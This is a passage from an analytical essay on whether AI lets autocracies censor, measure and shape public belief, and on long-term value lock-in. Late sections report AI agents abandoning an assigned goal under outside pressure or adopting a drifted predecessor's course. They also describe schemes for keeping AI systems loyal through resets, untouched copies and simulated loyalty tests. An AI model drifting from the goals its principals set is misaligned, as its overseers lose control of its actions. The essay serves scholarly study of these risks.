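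The public noticed both cases because the results were so odd. A slightly warmer tone towards one party would be much harder to spot. Users in a democracy can at least compare Grok's answer with those of its competitors, and journalists can publish the differences. In a country where every legal chatbot follows the same rules, comparing them would reveal less.

### Do slanted answers change users' minds?

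A slanted answer affects private preferences only if users believe it. Pan and Xu cite an experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2025) that concluded that biased AI can influence political decision-making. But the hidden arguments in Velez's eight-week trial had almost no effect.

A state-controlled chatbot might have more influence, because someone who asks DeepSeek about a protest already wants to know about it and will probably read the answer. But few people ask chatbots about politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to see little political news, which would make lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion difficult. It still lists state control over AI development among the ways AI is likely to affect politics most.

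A chatbot's slant can also reach people who use it to write but never ask it about politics. Ozerov gave models ordinary tasks that touched on sensitive matters, and some models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's most recent image model also did this. A student who asks for help with a geography handout may pass the wording on to a class without having an opinion on Taiwan.

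In that case the assistant has changed what the student says in public, but not necessarily what the student thinks. If thousands of people do the same, readers may conclude that everyone uses the official term. Writing assistants could therefore change what people think others believe, much as astroturfing does, except that the writers are real people who don't know they are taking part. People may also come to agree with sentences they have published under their own names. To test this, researchers could randomly assign writers to assistants with different slants and ask about their views some months later.

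A trial modelled on Chen and Yang's would provide better evidence about chatbots under state control. Researchers could give randomly chosen people in China access to a foreign chatbot, pay some of them to ask it about current affairs and compare their opinions with those of people who used only domestic chatbots. The researchers would also need to record which questions people asked.

The Chinese government has not encouraged people to befriend chatbots. In July 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance announced plans to withdraw features that let users create and chat with AI characters, as new rules on human-like AI took effect, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). An expert who helped draft ethical standards warned that such companions could make people more isolated. A government that planned to secure loyalty through AI companions, as Amodei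 fears, would have had reason to keep these features and control them. The Chinese government may still build its own companions, but for now it seems more worried about their effect on users than interested in using them to persuade.

### Why control is incomplete

A censor can read a social media post before deciding whether to delete it, but nobody can read everything a chatbot might write. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* explains that chatbots' output is unpredictable. A keyword filter may miss a criticism that uses none of the listed words, and a stricter filter deletes harmless conversations like Pan's about the Great Wall. Under the Chinese standard, a model can pass even if only 90% of the text it produces in tests, before any filter, is free of the listed risks.

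Small changes in how people use a model can also weaken its slant. Ozerov found that Chinese models were generally less favourable to China in English than in Chinese. They also seemed less likely to support official positions when he ran them inside software for coding agents. Companies apparently train their models mainly for ordinary conversations in Chinese, which is how most Chinese users will use them.

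Pan is optimistic mainly because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download these open-weight models, run them without the company's filters and train them further. China's 2023 rules don't apply to companies and institutions that develop or use AI without offering it to the public, so a university laboratory could in principle do this within the rules.

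Retraining a model can only partly remove its slant. Ozerov tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen that other developers had altered to reduce its slant. Some endorsed official positions less often, but the original slant could still reappear. People who don't know about the slant are also unlikely to remove it. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that users have downloaded Qwen more than three billion times and that American firms such as Airbnb and Uber use it. An open-weight model can therefore spread a government's views abroad, even though dissidents can retrain it to reduce the slant.

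Few people inside China are likely to use open weights, just as few use the holes in the Great Firewall. The government could order companies to stop publishing weights, which Pan thinks would leave the companies, and through them the government, in control of how people use AI. It couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind newer models.

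## Does AI tell rulers what people think, or mislead them?

A government that slants its chatbots still has to find out whether anyone believes them. It can ask, but people who fear the government will say they agree. Suppose approval of the president in one town rises from 85% to 95% after a year of propaganda. The propaganda may have worked, or the arrest of a local journalist may have frightened another tenth of the town into giving the safe answer. If the arrest caused the rise, the government has wasted its money and has more hidden opponents than it thinks.

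Some writers expect AI to let rulers work out people's real opinions from what they do. Others expect it to leave rulers even more misinformed, because the software would learn from people who are hiding their opinions.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe (2012) points out in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that dictators, despite their enormous power, cannot use force or money to find out whether people genuinely worship them. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, which gives him more reason to feel insecure.

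Nicolae Ceaușescu is the standard example of a ruler who misjudged what his people thought. In 1968 tens of thousands of Romanians cheered him in Bucharest's Palace Square when he condemned the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. He seems to have expected the same reception at his last rally in December 1989, and the video shows his shock when the crowd began to jeer.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) turns Wintrobe's idea into a mathematical model. In the model, a ruler and an opposition both see a cheering crowd, and neither knows whether the cheers are sincere. The ruler can call out his security forces, which is expensive but always keeps him in power. If he doesn't and the opposition challenges him, he stays in power only if he is popular.

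Let *p* be the chance that he is popular, as both sides judge it before they see the crowd. People always cheer a popular ruler, and they cheer an unpopular one out of fear with probability *q*, which rises with repression. Once the crowd has cheered, the chance that he is popular is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

In an example with invented figures, *p* is 30%, and the opposition acts if it thinks the ruler is more than 40% likely to be unpopular. A moderately repressive ruler loses 60% of what power is worth to him if he calls out the forces, while a severely repressive one loses only 20% because his forces are already on the payroll.

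| Repression | Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler (*q*) | Chance that a ruler they cheer is popular | What happens after the cheers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 68% | The opposition stays at home |
| Moderate | 50% | 46% | The ruler trusts the cheers, and the opposition challenges him |
| Severe | 90% | 32% | The ruler calls out his forces just in case |

Under severe repression, the ruler learns almost nothing from the cheers, which raise the estimate only from 30% to 32%, yet he is safe. The ruler most likely to fall by surprise is one who frightens people enough to make them pretend but still finds it difficult to crack down. Gehlbach and colleagues add that a partly competitive election can help him, because the opposition is less likely to challenge a ruler who has won one.

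A ruler can therefore keep power without knowing what people think, but without that knowledge he would find it much harder to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues improved their chatbots with a model that predicted which replies would be persuasive. They trained that model on ratings from volunteers who had nothing to fear. If a government used ratings from frightened citizens, its chatbot might learn to make people say they agreed, whether or not they did.

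### How AI could help

Autocrats already try to learn what people think without sharing the results with the public. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, mentions petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read. But keeping the results secret doesn't ensure that people answer honestly. In East Germany's secret surveys, most young people said they broadly agreed with their rulers a few months before the Berlin Wall fell.

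AI could let governments learn what people think without asking them. Dorota tells the pollster that she admires the president, but at home she skips his speech after four seconds and watches a comedian who mocks him. The historian Yuval Harari, whom Farrell quotes and disagrees with, argued that governments could collect such data from everyone and use it to work out what people want and manipulate it.

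Some evidence suggests that companies can build part of a system for estimating what citizens privately think. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. Its decisions often differed from those of human censors, and they concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. But a profile may show only what someone reads and writes about. To estimate private preferences from it, the developers would need to know what at least some of those people really thought.

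AI could also make rulers less dependent on officials, who may hide bad news to protect their careers. Margaret Roberts told Truex that a government could get information from a machine instead of from people whose incentives differ from its own. Jennifer Pan was less sure that AI would make governments better informed overall, because the models that sort information also produce much more that needs sorting.

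ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) reports that the Chinese Communist Party already uses large language models and other AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The report draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements.

### Facial recognition and protest

The best evidence that AI strengthens an autocracy is about controlling what people do, not knowing what they think. It comes from *AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), an earlier paper with the same title as Cao, Li and Yue's. Beraja's team combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million government contracts. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people.

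Local police in China bought more facial recognition AI after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest (roughly a typical difference between places and periods) was associated with an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases the next quarter. Fast-growing cities might have had both more unrest and more purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

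They could not measure whether the purchases worked by comparing cities that bought a lot of AI with cities that bought little, because police bought it where people were already protesting. Instead, they asked whether weather that usually encourages protest had less effect where the police already owned more AI:

- One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, though in the simplest version of the analysis this result was only marginally significant.
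- When police had bought high-resolution cameras as well, the reduction was about half.
- Cameras alone did not reduce unrest.
- AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the cause was probably not just that well-run cities buy more technology.

Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

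They measured unrest rather than opinion. Police can use facial recognition to identify protesters, and the fear of being recognised can keep people at home, but neither changes anyone's private preferences. Deterring protests may even leave the leadership less well informed, since Beijing can learn from a protest over unpaid wages that a factory isn't paying its workers.

### What the software has never seen

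Repression can also weaken the AI that a government uses for censorship. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Software learns to recognise forbidden posts from examples, but people who fear punishment don't write such posts, and censors delete many that do appear.

According to Farrell, Eddie Yang tested this with 10 million posts from the Chinese site Weibo and a model that a Chinese social media company had built to score how politically sensitive a post is. The AI censored less accurately when there had already been more censorship and repression, and this loss of accuracy was greatest during political crises.

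Adding more posts of the same kind hardly helped. If nobody on Weibo dares to call for the president's resignation, a collection ten times as large will still contain no examples of it. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, improved accuracy significantly. Uncensored sites abroad can therefore help a government censor at home. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) makes this point more generally about data from democracies.

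Nathan Law (2026), a democracy activist from Hong Kong, is more doubtful about foreign data. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, he argues that people in China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western sites, so imported posts are only partly useful. He reports that AI does the first scan and people still decide the ambiguous cases. His argument is compatible with Eddie Yang's result, since foreign posts could improve the software a great deal and still leave gaps.

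A crisis exposes these gaps because people suddenly say things they had kept to themselves. They may also protest in ways that filters weren't designed to catch. In November 2022, for example, Chinese protesters against pandemic lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper.

But a government can close some gaps quickly. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law writes that discussion of the subject rose sharply on Chinese sites before officials suppressed it. One user then joked about immortality in a private WeChat message to a colleague, but the message vanished from his phone and never arrived. That delay in censorship matters little when people are joking, but even a few hours could matter a lot during a cascade of protests.

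Eddie Yang's experiment tested censorship, so it is only indirect evidence about whether AI can measure opinion. But the same shortage of honest statements would affect both tasks. A crisis doesn't necessarily provide honest data either, because people who expect the opposition to win may start pretending to support it, as some did in Eastern Europe in 1989.

### False alarms and missed threats

Software that looks for opponents has to give each person a score, and officials have to choose the threshold above which a person counts as dangerous. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who may then turn against the government, while raising it misses more threats.

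The dilemma is severe because real threats are rare. In a city of a million people with 100 real threats, a test that catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 99 threats, but it would also flag about 10,000 other people. Only about one in a hundred flagged people would be a real threat.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The top and bottom rows here use invented error rates:

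| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | about 1,000 | 7% |
| Middle | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Low | 100 | 0 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue correctly that better AI cannot remove this trade-off, but it could make the trade-off much less severe. Running a second, equally accurate test on the roughly 10,000 people flagged in the middle row would leave 98 real threats and about 100 innocent people flagged. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, and both might flag a historian who reads a lot about revolutions. Even without a second test, about six officers could review all 10,000 files within a year, spending an hour on each.

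A brutal government might also arrest all 10,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such mistakes to create grievances and overload the security services, but some rulers can withstand both. In Iran, AI cameras used to detect women without headscarves did not stop women from defying the dress code or prevent mass protests in January 2026. The regime survived by killing protesters, perhaps more than 30,000.

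### Measuring a whole town

To find out whether propaganda is working, a ruler needs to know only what share of people dislike him, not which people. A fairly poor test can estimate that share if he knows how often the test is wrong.

Suppose 30% of Dorota's town dislikes the president. Software that studies residents' viewing habits flags 80% of the people who dislike him and 20% of those who don't. It flags 38% of the town, 24% correctly and 14% wrongly. An analyst who knows both rates can recover the true figure by subtracting 20 from 38 and dividing the result by 60, the difference between the two rates, which gives 0.3, or 30%.

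Now suppose the police arrest several people for watching the comedian, and others become more careful. The software now flags only 60% of those who dislike the president, so it flags 32% of the town. The analyst, still using the old error rates, subtracts 20 from 32, divides by 60 and reports that only 20% dislike him. Nobody has changed their mind, but it looks as if propaganda has persuaded a third of the president's opponents.

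The analyst would need a fresh sample of people whose real opinions are known to notice the mistake. A government that could easily get such a sample would have less need for the software. The government could run its own list experiments, but these have the problems researchers found in Russia and China, and they would have to be repeated after every crackdown.

### Errors that confirm themselves

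Mistakes like this can grow if a government acts on them. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI can trap autocrats in feedback loops, where the results of one biased decision become the data for the next.

For example, suppose two districts have equally many dissidents. By chance, 60 of last year's 100 political arrests were in the northern district, so the software sends 60% of the police there. The police find dissidents at the same rate in both districts, so 60 of this year's 100 arrests are again in the north. However many years this continues, the arrest record seems to confirm the software's prediction.

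AI can mislead democratic governments too, but journalists, courts and angry residents can point out the mistake. In an autocracy, censorship software may delete the complaints that would have revealed it. If the software removes every post about a failing hospital, leaders see fewer complaints and may conclude that the hospital has improved.

Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and presented Eddie Yang's work as the first real test of a similar idea. Yang showed that repression makes censorship software less accurate, but did not follow a government over time to see whether the errors grew.

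China's pandemic health codes show a simpler way for data to become unreliable. The system gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red one could confine them to their home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. Anyone who used the codes to measure infection would have wrongly concluded that the virus was spreading among the banks' customers.

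Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite the codes as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people protest and then abruptly loosens it. This example is weaker evidence for their argument about prediction, because people were protesting against years of lockdowns and might have done so even if every code had been correct.

### What more capable AI would change

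The shortage of examples is the limit that better AI is most likely to reduce. A large language model has learned from a huge amount of text, including many complaints about governments, so it doesn't need thousands of local examples. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that such models could learn to identify political dissent from only a few examples.

China's censorship rules for AI models cover only chatbots offered to the public, so a security ministry could use an uncensored model. A censor who relied on DeepSeek might have the same trouble as Roberts, who told Truex that it had refused to answer some of her questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong.

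More capable AI would also make fewer errors when searching for rare threats, and could keep up with new slang by studying how people use it. It would still struggle with a form of protest that nobody has tried, though probably for less time than current AI.

Fear is harder to overcome, because people change their behaviour once they learn what the government is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian relate this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If Dorota hears that the police visited a neighbour who watched the comedian, she will stop watching too, and the software will lose a clue to her opinion. The government could keep the clue reliable by never punishing anyone for it, but would then have to leave known opponents alone.

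AI that draws on thousands of small clues might ease this choice, since people can't disguise everything they do, and can't avoid giving clues they don't know about. But the developers would still need some honest answers to learn which clues indicate dislike of the president, and to check after each crackdown that those clues still do.

Better technology does little to change the incentives of the people who run the system. Officials decide what it measures and who sees the results, and companies that sell it have reason to exaggerate its accuracy. The ruler's own incentives can also be a problem. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a theoretical model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, so he comes to value loyalty over competence in his subordinates and makes worse decisions. Such a ruler might also prefer an AI system that reports good news, or his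 engineers might be too afraid to give him one that reports bad news.

A ruler could bypass his officials by having AI report directly to him, especially if he compared systems built by separate teams. This would help when officials hide a riot or invent a successful harvest. It would help less with finding out what people privately want, because both systems could be wrong in the same way if they relied on information from the same frightened population.

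Nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI can infer political opinions accurately in a country where people hide them. Researchers could use people's online behaviour to predict support for the government in several regions, then compare the predictions with anonymous surveys. They would need to repeat the comparison after a wave of arrests, to see whether the AI wrongly predicts more support when people have only become more afraid to criticise the government.

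## Could shaped beliefs last for centuries?

A government that knew what its people thought, and could change it, would still have to keep doing both for a very long time. Suppose a regime has a 90% chance of surviving each generation of 25 years. A thousand years is 40 generations, so its chance of lasting that long is 0.9 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 1.5%. The answer depends heavily on the starting figure:

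| Chance of surviving each generation | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | practically zero |
| 99% | 67% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 67% |

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would have to keep its risk of collapse to about one in 58,000 per generation. That would mean eliminating almost every cause of collapse, not just coups or revolts. Even a million years is short of lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term.

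These figures assume that the risk stays the same as a regime ages. Marten Scheffer and his colleagues studied how risk changed with age in 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Their paper, *The vulnerability of aging states*, reports that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, and that some states lasted for millennia. Even the longest-lived states are weak evidence about beliefs, since a state can survive while its rulers' values change completely.

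MacAskill thinks a determined government could do better, through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of collapse starts at 10% per generation and halves every generation. The regime then has about an 81% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and almost the same chance of lasting a million, because nearly all the risk comes early. But if the risk stops falling at 1% per generation, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is below 2%.

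### Institutions run by AI

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and his co-authors list four things that have brought down governments or changed their values: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology and rebellion from within. They argue that all four may matter less in future. A world government would leave no foreign states to intervene. A coalition that dominated the world and had enough loyal AI would have little to fear from new technology. To deal with ageing, death and disloyal supporters, a state could give its essential work to AGI systems that pursue one fixed goal, such as obeying a particular group of people, honouring a religion or keeping decisions democratic.

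The state would first have to preserve the goal exactly. A written text would lose too much, because nobody can ask the people who wrote it how the goal applies to a new technology, as with the Bible today. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing a whole mind that later generations could question, either an AI system that has discussed the goal with the founders at length or a digital copy of a human brain. Copying errors are easy to control. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. If the state kept copies on several continents, no local disaster could destroy them all.

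Keeping the AI systems that do the work faithful to the goal is harder, because they have to learn about a changing world and what they learn may change their goals. For an important decision, the institution could start up an untouched copy of the original mind, brief it and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court. The institution could also give several copies the facts in different orders and treat any disagreement as a warning. It could reset its ordinary systems often and test their loyalty in simulated crises. If an argument kept corrupting them, it could ban the argument, and in an extreme case it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

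The same systems could watch the population. Finnveden and his co-authors note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, if suitable AI had existed. They estimate that computing prices have fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If prices kept falling at even the slowest of those rates, the cost would drop to about $2,400 a year after 20 years.

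An institution like this could also keep its schools and chatbots teaching the same ideology to every generation. Shaped beliefs seem to need this constant reinforcement, which in the past has stopped whenever the regime fell.

Finnveden and his co-authors are confident that goals can be stored and that an institution that already dominates the world can be defended. They are less sure that AI systems can be kept loyal, which depends on solving the alignment problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. They expect that solving an easier version of the problem would be enough, because a dominant institution could make do with AI of human ability and ban anything more capable. They know of no credible objection to the possibility of total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift.

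Experiments on current AI agents give some idea of the difficulty. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise the profits of an imaginary investment fund, then sent them messages pressing them to buy shares in low-emission companies instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal, but the newer models, all from 2025, kept to theirs for all 30 rounds.

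The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and showed them its record. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. This matters for Finnveden's proposal because an untouched copy of the founding mind would also have to read about what had happened since it was stored. If systems that had drifted wrote that history, the copy might adopt their errors. Giving several copies different accounts would help only if some accounts came from systems that had not drifted.

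Long runs can also go wrong without outside pressure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for a long time. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. Frequent resets would probably fix much of this, and future AI may be far more reliable. But these tests cover at most weeks or months of simulated business, so they provide little evidence about how AI would behave over a thousand years.

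### Undying rulers and made-to-order subjects

A ruler who did not want to hand power to an institution might try to stay alive. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI that closely imitated him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Advances in medicine might also stop people from ageing.

Ending aging would by itself keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, according to an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and his co-authors cite. Presumably coups, revolts and wars would still remove most dictators. A government made up of copies of one person might prevent coups, but Finnveden and his co-authors point out that the copies could come into conflict because each would look after its own happiness.

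MacAskill also expects people to gain much more control over their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party member could prove his loyalty by making it irreversible. If people also gave themselves a wish to keep the new preference, they would have no reason to undo the change. A ruler could require this of his heirs to prevent one of them from becoming a reformer like Gorbachev. But he would have to trust the engineers who made the change, and he might hesitate to fix an heir's beliefs permanently if doing so gave the heir a reason to want the throne early.

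In MacAskill's most extreme scenario, a dictatorship's subjects endorse it because someone designed them to. Most new beings would probably be AI systems, whose makers would choose their preferences. With advanced enough technology, parents or governments could also choose the preferences of human children.

MacAskill's designed subjects would have no earlier opinions to return to, whereas a chatbot argues with people who already have opinions, friends and memories. Most of a chatbot's effect on political views disappears within a year. Schools are a closer comparison because they reach children before their views have settled, but even among pupils of the Nazi regime's schools and youth groups, only a minority were committed antisemites later in life.

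The experiments on chatbots, textbooks and radio, with their large effects and rapid fading, therefore provide very little evidence about whether anyone could design a loyal human being. Doing so would take a knowledge of the brain that nobody has. Developers already choose the values of AI systems, though imperfectly, so a future state might have a sincerely loyal population mainly because most of its population was software. Designing Dorota's grandchildren to be loyal would be much harder, and making Dorota herself loyal would be harder still, because she grew up without anyone designing her.

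### Would a ruler still need people to believe?

People have long argued that every government depends on belief. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that dictators had to follow public opinion or face overthrow, so a dictatorship and a democracy with the same public opinion would have the same policies. Caplan (2007) replies in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* that Mises greatly overestimated the power of revolution to discipline dictators. In Svolik's count, popular uprisings removed only about a tenth of the autocrats who lost power by irregular means, which supports Caplan.

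AI could weaken rulers' dependence on their citizens much further. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that elites have always needed other people to work, invent and fight. If AI and robots did all three, rulers would lose much of their reason to provide schools, welfare or a vote. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, in which the elite might eventually see no reason for the masses to exist.

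Finnveden and his co-authors also expect a dominant institution run by loyal AI to have little need for propaganda or control over which ideas people hear, since people who hated it could not threaten it. It would mainly have to stop them from building very destructive weapons or escaping into space to found a rival. They allow exceptions for ideas that might corrupt the AI systems themselves and inventions that might let others build better AI than the institution's own.

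If they are right, a regime could become permanent while its subjects believed whatever they liked. Its values would still be locked in, because the definition of lock-in concerns the values of those with power. Dorota could take down the president's portrait and tell every customer that he was a crook, and nothing would happen as a result.

A ruler might still shape beliefs for several reasons. Machines will not replace every soldier, engineer and power-station worker at once, and those who remain can refuse orders. Even after they are all replaced, discontented people could do damage. Finnveden and his co-authors are most unsure about cybersecurity, because a single successful attack might do more harm where one institution runs everything. Contented subjects would also be cheaper to govern than resentful ones under constant surveillance, though this advantage shrinks as computing gets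 cheaper.

Rulers may also want belief for its own sake. In *The totalitarian threat*, a 2008 chapter, Caplan argues that twentieth-century totalitarian governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and that most of it was an attempt to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. A leader with a robot army might have less use for such servants, but usefulness was not Mao and Stalin's only reason for trying to create them.

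Mass persuasion is therefore likely to matter most for a regime's survival while the regime still depends on people but is building machines to replace them. The effect would not have to last for centuries. If propaganda kept the army loyal for ten years and robots were ready to replace it in the ninth, the propaganda would have helped to make the regime permanent even if everyone stopped believing it in the eleventh. Fear, money or luck could also keep the army loyal for those ten years, though, so this is a reason to worry about any kind of temporary power, not persuasion in particular.

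### Lock-in without a tyrant

**Elites who need a majority.** Most of these scenarios involve one ruler who wants everyone to agree with him. In the mathematical model in *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025), a governing elite that needs a majority often chooses to create disagreement among citizens.

In the model, the elite chooses between two policies and can carry out its choice only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to change the level of support, but large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. It may prefer a different policy next time if circumstances change.

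Suppose, with invented figures, that getting its way is worth 1 to the elite and that moving opinion by *x* percentage points costs (*x*/20)², so a 10-point shift costs 0.25. The elite wants to build a dam, which 60% of the public supports, but there is an even chance that next year it will want to cancel the dam. If it leaves opinion alone, there is a 50% chance it will have to spend 0.25 next year to lower support to 50%, an expected cost of 0.125. If it spends about 0.03 now to lower support to about 57%, its total expected cost over the two years falls to about 0.08.

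The elite spends money to weaken support for its own policy because an evenly divided public is the cheapest to move in either direction. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never pushes opinion further from an even split, and moves it towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

The calculation changes if a second elite, which always wants the opposite policy, will govern next year. If the first elite leaves support for the dam at 60%, the second will lower it to 50%, at a cost of 0.25, and cancel the project. If the first raises support to 70%, reversing the policy would cost the second as much as it would gain, so it leaves opinion alone. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions.

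Cheaper persuasion can remove this protection. If the cost of any given shift falls to a quarter, the second elite can afford to move opinion by 40 points, and the first would need 90% support to be safe. If the cost falls much further, even unanimous support is not enough. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, high costs can preserve a broad consensus, while low costs push society towards an even split.

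This model is theoretical and uses no data. It treats public opinion as a single number that stays where the last elite left it, whereas real persuasion fades. It also assumes that rulers need a majority and care only about policy. A dictator who wanted devotion, or who could govern without public support, would have different incentives. But the model gives a reason to doubt that better persuasion technology leads to fixed beliefs. Rulers who expect to change their minds may want citizens whose opinions can still be changed, so they might stay in power while public opinion keeps shifting.

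**Users and chatbots learn from each other.** Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that beliefs could also become fixed without anyone planning it, because chatbots learn from people and people learn from chatbots. Suppose Dorota tells a chatbot that a local herb cures headaches. Its developers train the next version on conversations like hers, and that version then tells her that the herb works. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more certain, although the chatbot's answer is partly based on what she told it.

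Qiu and colleagues put this into a model in which one AI system and many users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's opinion and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. The group's belief ends up false when

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Each time an old opinion goes from the users to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by the number on the left. If that number is 0.9, the opinion keeps only about half a per cent of its original weight after 50 round trips, and new evidence outweighs it. If the number is 1.1, the opinion's weight grows more than 100-fold, and new evidence hardly matters. With 100 users, the number exceeds 1 if the users and the AI each give the other's opinion slightly more than a tenth of the weight they give their own.

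The condition may be harder to meet than it looks, even with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less when it comes from a larger group. The users in the model also never talk to each other, and nobody checks whether the AI's information is independent.

The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 AI agents, each with an opinion on a question from an internet debating forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" without knowing that its views came from the agents themselves. On all four questions tested, the agents' opinions ended up close together near one extreme. But language models told to trust an authority may change their opinions more easily than people would.

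Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas were in messages that 167,062 users sent to versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward when each of three new versions arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

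Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The evidence also comes from what people typed, which is a poor guide to what they believed. Someone who learns that a chatbot is good at tax questions may ask it about little else and keep their old opinions about religion.

Nobody chooses which belief wins in this process, so it would not by itself serve a government. A government that controlled the chatbot could try to steer the process in its own favour, perhaps with the scripted news that already appears in training data. It is not yet known whether a small push would be enough.

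**People who protect their own beliefs.** Some people may want an AI to keep their beliefs from changing. A religious believer could ask an assistant to answer every objection to his faith, screen out hostile articles and warn him when a friend seemed to be persuading him otherwise. This needs none of the brain technology that MacAskill describes, and the believer would have chosen it, unlike the voters in Velez's experiment with a secretly biased assistant.

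Giving everyone a personal AI might not prevent lock-in. Qiu and colleagues point out that it might only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. The resulting fixed camps could frustrate a dictator as much as a reformer. A government could still benefit if its supporters used AI to stay loyal while its opponents kept an open mind. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who use AI in this way for years become harder to persuade.

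### Why values might change anyway

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would produce stable values. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he notes that firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Computer programs have no natural lifespan either, but people keep changing them and they decay. Hanson also sees no reason why immortality should let anyone take over the world, since he can easily imagine many immortals competing. He thinks MacAskill's argument requires one AI system to get far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

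MacAskill's 2025 essay, which Hanson was not answering, relies less on immortality and adds the untouched copies that check their successors. Firms have no such copies, and their values change partly because their founders leave, whereas a stored AI system could give the same judgments after 500 years. Hanson's comparison with software is harder to dismiss. People alter old programs because the world changes and the programs stop being useful, and a government that relied on a 500-year-old AI system would have the same problem. It could stop the world from changing so that the system stayed useful, as Finnveden and his co-authors suggest, but only if it controlled the whole world.

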